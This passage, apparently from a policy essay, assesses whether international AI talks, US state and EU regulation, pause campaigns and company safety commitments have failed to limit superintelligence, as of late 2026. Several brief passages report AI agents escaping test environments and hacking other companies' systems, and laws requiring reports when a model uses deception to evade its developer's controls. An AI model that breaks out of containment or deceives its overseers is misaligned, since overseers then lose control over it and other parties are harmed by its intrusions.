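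Some capture of reviewers will remain. Armstrong says that when regulation has a known flaw, such as corruption or capture, companies must take responsibility for the safety of their own products. This asks companies to take more care, but it doesn't give activists permission to take over from a captured reviewer, or give anyone permission to harm others. Still, a route can be exhausted even if a captured council refuses to say so, and an actor who defied the council might be right. That actor would need evidence of capture other than the refusal itself, such as payments from a company or a suppressed report. It should also try to convince people who don't share its fears, such as a former arms-control negotiator and a legislator who has worked on AI bills. Protesters have no official reviewer, but they can consult people like these within a few days.

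## Have international talks on AI failed?

Governments have discussed AI at summits, at the United Nations and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. None of these talks has produced a binding limit on developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Whether that counts as failure depends partly on how much governments asked of one another, which so far has been very little.

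### The case for failure

In March 2026, Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, published perhaps the strongest case that international talks on AI have failed. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that international AI governance "has so far failed" and that coordination is "close to impossible".

People who think the talks have failed point mainly to the rivalry between the United States and China. The American government has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through an international agreement, since it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would reveal its companies' training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller powers are reluctant to accept strict rules because they worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology. UN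 bodies can't enforce anything, and their search for consensus tends to weaken agreements. Companies also outspend regulators. One estimate put the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026 at $527 billion, while the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing its AI Act. Finally, governments disagree about basic facts, partly because companies hold most of the evidence.

Some of these obstacles matter less than others for a treaty on superintelligence. A government can forbid something without outspending a company, and two governments can sign an agreement without the UN. American reluctance and Chinese secrecy are more serious, because no limit would work without both countries. The Soviet Union's refusal to admit inspectors looked just as hard to overcome, but in 1963 negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the test ban. Monitoring AI chips, as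 the draft superintelligence treaty proposes, might similarly let inspectors check compliance without seeing much of what is inside a model.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system, could break the deadlock by making inaction so damaging that governments briefly drop their objections. They therefore want governments to prepare treaty texts and agree on red lines in advance. They use the word "failed", but if such a crisis could come in time, the talks they describe have stalled in the sense used here.

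A crisis often doesn't lead to an international agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter, compares several past disasters. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments concluded two binding conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan, and Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no international agreement at all. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders and had an obvious source, and both Cold War blocs already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could draft a treaty quickly. AI has no comparable agency, and it can be hard to prove that AI caused an incident. The Chernobyl conventions required states to warn and help one another after an accident but didn't limit what reactors they could build. An AI crisis could easily produce the same sort of agreement, which would not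 stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Summits and UN bodies

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments went further and promised to work towards thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless its developer reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit adopted no thresholds. It dealt mostly with the benefits of AI and who would share in them, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. The organisers had called the Bletchley meeting a "safety" summit, but they called the Paris meeting an "action" summit and the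 next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, an "impact" summit.

Governments set themselves a deadline for saying which frontier AI risks would be too great, then moved on to other subjects without finishing. This is the clearest failure in the record, but the task was modest, and an agreement to prevent those risks would still have had to come later.

The UN General Assembly set up two further bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a place to discuss it. Neither can impose rules, and neither covers military AI. They might reduce disagreement about the facts, which would make a later treaty easier. But nobody gave them the job of limiting frontier AI, so it would be unfair to say they had failed at it. The same is true of much else governments have tried. According to Wilkinson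 and colleagues, most existing efforts are about transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint, and few try to constrain frontier capabilities.

Talks about other uses of AI have had mixed results. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding treaty that requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. Governments can therefore reach binding agreements on AI, at least when those agreements require little of the leading developers.

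A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China endorsed the first declaration in 2023 but not the second in 2024, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the text, and neither China nor the United States did.

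### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the two governments mostly set out rival plans. In July the Trump administration published a strategy for winning the AI race, and a few days later China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

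The US and China resumed contacts on AI in 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communication about serious incidents.

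The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses the term "AI". The name is therefore no evidence that the two governments are negotiating about AI that far exceeds human ability. Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel.

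On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead, and notes that the Commerce Department had just tightened China's access to advanced chips. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, and on the 24th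 Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggested that it should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

The agreements between Trump and Xi go beyond what Chatham House's researchers saw in March, when they wrote that competition between the United States and China had brought discussions of global governance to a standstill. But the agreements all concern sharing information or how armies use AI, and none restricts what either country may build. The incident channel might lead to something more. The Option Space notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test-ban treaty in August. But the hotline itself limited nothing, and the two governments had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for nearly five years.

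Trump's own position is unclear. Early in November, Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call at the same meeting for the United States and China to keep AI under human control.

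The condition about China is encouraging because it is an objection to stopping alone, which a treaty binding both countries would answer. No treaty would answer an objection to any robust regulation. However, Trump was speaking about regulation in general, which is weaker evidence than the refusal of a particular offer would be. Xi's words are also weak evidence, because the country that is behind gains more if both slow down, and Xi didn't name a limit that China would accept.

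### Has any government proposed a limit?

No government appears to have formally proposed a binding international limit on developing superintelligence. This is hard to prove, because an offer could have been confidential, but no public initiative is a government proposal for such a limit. China's 2025 proposal was for an organisation that could one day discuss limits. The Bletchley declaration recognised a danger but prohibited nothing. A research institute wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, and no government has proposed it to the others.

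The closest any leader has come is probably British prime minister Andy Burnham's call on 30 November 2026 for a "Manchester Compact". He told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good purposes and kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree to the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency.

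Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The principle that humans must always retain control would, if taken seriously, rule out building a superintelligence that nobody could control. But Burnham didn't say whether the compact would be binding, how anyone would decide that a planned system was too dangerous, or what would happen to a country that built one anyway. At this stage the compact is an invitation to negotiate. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and these could add specific terms. The standards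 will be much more useful if they include rules that a company or government could clearly violate.

Britain's change of course also shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the government had promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Burnham became prime minister in July, and *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September he was planning to broker a global agreement through the G20. However, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law. Britain will therefore have an excuse not to legislate if the other governments take years to answer.

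### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, let us check how well people can tell stalled talks from failed ones. These talks are about a use of AI in war, so an agreement wouldn't limit frontier AI. But they have gone on for 13 years, long enough for many observers to lose hope in them.

The talks on killer robots take place under a convention on conventional weapons with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that after eight years the members had agreed to keep talking but not to negotiate a treaty. Early in 2026 Hiebert wrote that the talks "may be nearing their twilight" and that it was magical thinking to expect the great powers to give up a technology that served their interests.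 A group of government experts finished three years of work in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called their report significantly watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

The members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words. After four in the morning on 21 November, they agreed to hold further talks to develop rules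 within two years, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

News agencies described the outcome of the UN talks on killer robots differently. ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the effort to set firm rules "ran aground". The headline of an AFP report, The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), makes the outcome sound like a breakthrough. Both descriptions are fair. The UN secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal in 2026 and didn't get one, but anyone who had expected the talks to collapse could be relieved.

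Someone who declared the talks over in the spring would have been wrong, but only because governments agreed to continue them for two more years. Hiebert was largely right about the great powers, which kept binding language out of the decision. Years of deadlock and gloomy commentary are therefore poor evidence that talks are about to end. The fact that talks continue is also poor evidence that they will succeed, because Russia will be able to block a treaty in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

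Thirteen years of talks may also have been too long. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have already used such weapons in a few places, though not yet widely. The talks have probably failed if the aim was to have rules before anyone used the weapons. But if the aim is to prevent widespread use, they have only stalled, and may now be making slight progress.

Some observers suggest continuing outside the UN framework, where no single country could block a treaty. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and had a treaty in 14 months. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty was still worth having because many other armies gave up their mines. This approach would not work for superintelligence, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave the most advanced projects untouched.

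### The six questions

The six questions about stalled negotiations apply to the talks on frontier AI. The answers below are about negotiating a binding limit on superintelligence.

1. **Was there a genuine offer?** Apparently not. Burnham's compact may become one.
2. **Did anyone repeat and vary it?** No, since there was nothing to repeat. The summits changed the subject after Seoul, which is different from offering new terms on the same subject.
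3. **Did those with the power to agree take part?** The United States and China have attended summits and hold their own dialogue. They have had chances to discuss a limit, but nobody seems to have formally asked them to accept one.
4. **Is the obstacle lasting or contingent?** It is some of each. The rivalry between the two countries will outlast both presidents, and so will China's reluctance to open its laboratories. American hostility to regulation depends much more on who is in office and what they fear.
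5. **What event could remove it?** A frightening accident might, if people could clearly trace it to AI and it harmed several countries. So might a way to verify limits without exposing company secrets, or a president who wanted a deal.
6. **Could that event happen, and an agreement follow and take effect, in the time left?** This depends almost entirely on the forecast.

For the last question, suppose again that the window closes when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts the chance of that happening before 2028 at about even. The G20 leaders aren't due to consider the Manchester Compact until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. On this forecast, the G20 could easily be too late, and talks as slow as those on autonomous weapons would be hopeless. If the experts surveyed in the spring are right, even talks that lasted 13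 years would probably end in time. A direct deal between two presidents could be much faster than either process, like the last stage of the test-ban talks in 1963.

The summits are the best evidence that talks have failed. After three years they have produced no binding limit, governments have abandoned the one task that might have led to one, and the leader of the most important country now opposes robust regulation of any kind. This is a good reason to expect little from another summit, but it doesn't show that a treaty has failed, because governments never tried to negotiate one at the summits. People who say a treaty is out of reach are claiming that seeking one would be futile, and their best evidence is Chatham House's list of obstacles.

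The best case for calling the talks "stalled" is the contact between the US and China. They have made no progress on limits, but they have a dialogue, a planned incident channel and leaders who meet often. Both also say they want humans to keep control, at least of major military decisions. The weakness of this case is that the two governments never started talks about limits, so those talks can't have stalled.

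International talks on AI are best described as "barely tried". Anyone defending that description has to explain why governments have stayed silent, and one explanation is that they already know their rivals would refuse. Fearon thought that a Russian promise of restraint before 1914 wasn't worth proposing, for a similar reason. But officials can be wrong about what a rival would accept, as the Soviet reversal on nuclear tests showed, and asking would take little effort. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and no government has publicly asked either of them to accept a specific limit on superintelligence.

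## Have regulation, pause campaigns and company commitments failed?

Governments have barely tried to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, but people have seriously tried the other three cooperative routes. Since 2023, several legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI, well over 100,000 people have signed calls for a pause or a ban, and the leading developers have published safety policies and then revised them. These efforts have made AI companies disclose more about their work but have done much less to stop AI development.

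### Laws that require disclosure

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that focuses on transparency. The veto therefore did not mean that regulation in California was finished, although one could fairly argue that SB 53 is no substitute for SB 1047.

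SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028. The think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that states kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration was trying to dismantle regulation it considered burdensome.

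These laws leave a good deal unreported. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. A company generally has to report a safety incident only if it caused actual harm. The laws also require a report when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. This category is the most useful here because such a report could arrive before anyone had died.

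The penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that has just crossed the threshold and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. That may persuade a company to file a report, since filing costs little, but it would not deter a company from building something it expected to be worth billions.

A company could obey all three state laws and still build a superintelligence, as long as it published its framework and reported its incidents on time. These disclosures might help indirectly, because legislators who want stronger rules need evidence and the companies hold most of it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also predicts that how California carries out SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

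### Powers to stop a release

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

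Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, a company could train a superintelligence in Texas, use it only for its own research, never offer it to European customers, and face little risk of EU enforcement. The Commission's power to keep a product off the market does not protect against a system that becomes dangerous in the laboratory.

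The US government blocked two AI models in June 2026, although the country has no law written to block dangerous models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). The public lost access to both models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only.

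This episode is strong evidence that the American government will sometimes restrain its own AI companies. An administration that had promised not to license models stopped a release within days, using a law that Congress had passed for other purposes. But the officials were worried mainly about hacking, and they restricted distribution, not training. The power also depends heavily on what one president wants. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its rules for reviewing models in August but had still not published them. Senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a rigorous review process needs a basis in statute.

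### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved slowly. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At about that time, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another proposed bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

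The proposals have changed faster than they have advanced through Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

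The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally, which would close the gap the European law may leave open. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Many researchers expect this to be the quickest way to superintelligence.

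| Measure | Disclosure, testing or audits | Stopping a release | Limiting development | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | In force |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | No | Starts January 2027, audits 2028 |
| US export controls | No | Yes | No | In force |
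| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Discussion draft |

The only measure in the table that would directly limit development is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Its sponsors are still asking for comments. The current Congress ends in early January, so they will have to reintroduce any bill in the next one.

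### What the pause campaigns asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause voluntarily and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Two months later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies continued to develop AI.

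In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed this one. In a survey the institute published with it, 64 per cent of Americans said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be. The institute had an interest in that result, and people often tell pollsters they support things they wouldn't vote for.

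The next large appeal came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. It says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

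The employees asked for the means to slow AI development later, if that proved necessary. Press coverage made the request sound bolder. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says they urged the government to slow development. Their request is weaker than the one in the 2023 letter, but the employees are much better placed to carry it out.

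In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. He argued that recent incidents and the possibility of misuse, including biological threats, suggested that AI had crossed a safety threshold (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*). His letter was not legally binding. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model in late September because of safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But that decision was voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse it at any time.

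The campaigns have therefore not obtained the pause they wanted, though they may have changed what legislators are willing to propose. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities resemble the pacing that the employees asked for in their July statement. The statement may not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that same month and frightened many people who never read it.

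### The midterms

A pause campaign also needs politicians who think that voters care. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the elections and pro-safety groups had done well, and it judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

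But the election results don't show that voters want a pause. Transformer found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Most of those measures were about data centres, and supporters of the measures complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who votes against a data centre because it will raise electricity prices may have no opinion about superintelligence, and might accept the data centre if the company paid for the power.

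Hashim and colleagues mention a later Transformer poll, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. This poll is more directly relevant, but the next president takes office in January 2029, which could easily be too late if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right.

Most large campaign groups have not given up on peaceful advocacy. Connor Leahy of ControlAI wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, as building a nuclear bomb is, but told Democracy Now! that the best thing citizens can do is contact their lawmakers. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

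Campaign groups find it hard to admit failure, so their optimism is weak evidence by itself. But they can also point to events that outsiders can check. When they wrote to the Senate, the leading House proposal contained no limits on the growth of capabilities, but a bipartisan draft included such limits less than three months later.

### What the companies promised

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this was the most demanding promise AI developers had made together, because it covered development as well as release. However, each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them.

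Most of the leading developers published frameworks, but not all of them kept to the spirit of the promise. In August 2025, sixty British legislators signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied it. The letter shows that critics can use even a voluntary promise to press a company.

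Some companies then weakened their own policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped a central promise of its safety policy, not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead. Five months later he signed the employees' request for tools to slow the whole industry, which is consistent with his objection to stopping alone.

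The newest promise is an accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor, and have a committee of directors review the results. The companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the head of Meta reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

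The accord originally had no dates, but the companies and the White House agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first review by an independent board committee.

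Published deadlines are an improvement, because on 1 February anyone will be able to see which ones the companies missed. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't specify a level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company could meet every deadline while building the system that the campaigners fear. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on this point.

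### What a broken promise shows

A company's broken promise could mean that voluntary coordination has failed or that it needs enforcement, depending on why the company broke the promise.

Like the two governments described earlier, the companies may be in a stag hunt, in which each would rather stop than race if it could trust the others to stop. If so, their promises failed only because none of them could check on its rivals, and a law binding them all would give them what they wanted. OpenAI's clause about rivals, Kaplan's remark to Time and the diagnosis in *Pacing the Frontier* all fit this explanation.

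Alternatively, the companies might race even if they knew their rivals would stop, because they expected to make more money that way. Their promises would then have been only publicity. A law could still restrain them, but they would fight it or push for one too weak to do so. In that case, the broken promises suggest that regulation could fail too.

Companies' lobbying gives some evidence about which explanation is right, but it is mixed. A company can sincerely want a law and still try to get one that suits it. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices in September, urging them to pass basic safety legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October.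 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were.

A firm public offer to stop if named rivals did the same under inspection would be better evidence than lobbying, but no leading developer appears to have made one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, probably came closest in January 2026, when he said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote when signing *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The most promising kind of voluntary coordination therefore remains almost untried.

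The record does justify giving up on unenforced promises made by each company separately. Competition has already weakened them, and competitive pressure will increase as the systems become more valuable. The groups that wrote to the Senate largely agreed, saying that the recent commitments were a step forward but "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They concluded that Congress should make audits mandatory, which supports trying a different cooperative route rather than abandoning cooperation.

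### Whether partial success counts

An optimist can say that these routes are obviously open, since within about two years the debate in the United States moved from a vetoed bill in one state to draft federal legislation that could limit how fast AI improves. A pessimist can reply that no law now in force would stop the dangerous work, that the rest is activity rather than progress, and that making companies disclose a danger does not reduce it.

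The pessimist is right about what the routes have achieved so far, but a route has failed only if it also has no reasonable prospect of succeeding in the time left. The optimist is addressing this second condition. Past victories are evidence of future success only if they overcame obstacles similar to those that remain. Companies can publish a safety framework at little expense, so the passage of SB 53 is weak evidence that legislators would ban a technology that those companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing. The export controls of June 2026 are better evidence, because they kept two valuable products from the public.

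Weak laws can also get in the way of strong ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan from June that would have stopped states from applying their own AI rules for three years. For anyone who expects superintelligence within that time, the plan would have ruled out state regulation as a route to safety. One safety group said the federal law offered in exchange did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft could similarly forestall stronger regulation. But all three of the December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

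### Different aims, different verdicts

Regulation has partly achieved the aim of finding out what AI companies are doing. Two more state laws are about to take effect, and the EU can demand to evaluate models itself. There is no plausible case for breaking the law to get this information when lawful methods are already working.

Whether regulation has failed is less clear if the aim is to keep dangerous models off the market. The European Commission has the legal power to block them, and the American government has done so once, using a power meant for other purposes. Neither arrangement is secure, since the Commission has yet to restrict a model and the White House could reverse its position at any time. Still, this route worked as recently as June, so it can't reasonably be called futile in December.

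Most people who argue for decisive action want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and nothing now in force would do that. Voluntary promises have proved insufficient. Pause campaigns have not led to a pause, but they work through companies and legislatures, so their prospects now depend largely on Congress. The SAFE AI Act would not ban superintelligence outright, and it would bind only companies within reach of American law. Still, a regulator that fully used its powers under the Act could probably prevent an American company from building superintelligence.

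The main difficulty is time. Hashim and colleagues say that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed it in June 2027, these measures would begin in December 2028. We assume, as before, that the window closes when AGI arrives, and we use the same half-yearly chances of closure for each forecast. On the experts' forecast, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the window would still be open in December 2028. The chance is about 75 per cent on Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, and only about 30 per cent on the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

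The emergency orders look much better, because even on the November forecast they would have about a 74 per cent chance of coming in time. They would help only if officials recognised the danger before a company finished building the system and were willing to act on it. The sponsors could also shorten the 18 months, and campaigners who accept the short forecasts have good reason to ask them to.

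Someone who says that regulation can't prevent superintelligence has to argue that Congress won't pass a law to prevent it, that Trump won't sign one, or that it will come too late. Any of these may prove true. Trump said in September that he would never stifle the technology's growth, though his administration had taken two models away from the public in June. Legislators published the strongest of the bills on 2 December, and no committee has yet voted on it.

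## Whether ongoing negotiations defeat a last-resort claim

Negotiations are usually still under way when an actor claims that they have failed. In December 2026, for example, bills and dialogues on AI were still in progress, so anyone who called the cooperative routes exhausted would have been told that another meeting was due soon. There are three views about how much ongoing negotiations matter. On the bar view, nobody may claim last resort while negotiations continue. On the presumption view, ongoing negotiations count against the claim, but evidence of bad faith or that time to act is running out can outweigh them. On the odds view, only the chance of success matters, whether or not anyone is still negotiating.

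### The case for each view

Outsiders can apply the bar view's rule without estimating anything, because they only need to check whether the parties have agreed to meet again. The rule also protects diplomacy. If a government may attack whenever it thinks talks are going badly, its invitation to talk could be a trap, and sensible opponents will stay away or concede nothing.

The hardest case for the bar view is an endless sham negotiation. A developer could protect itself by always agreeing to one more meeting, which would let the party creating the danger decide whether anyone may stop it. A defender of the bar view can reply that sham talks don't count as ongoing. But then somebody has to judge which talks are shams, and the rule loses the clarity that made it attractive.

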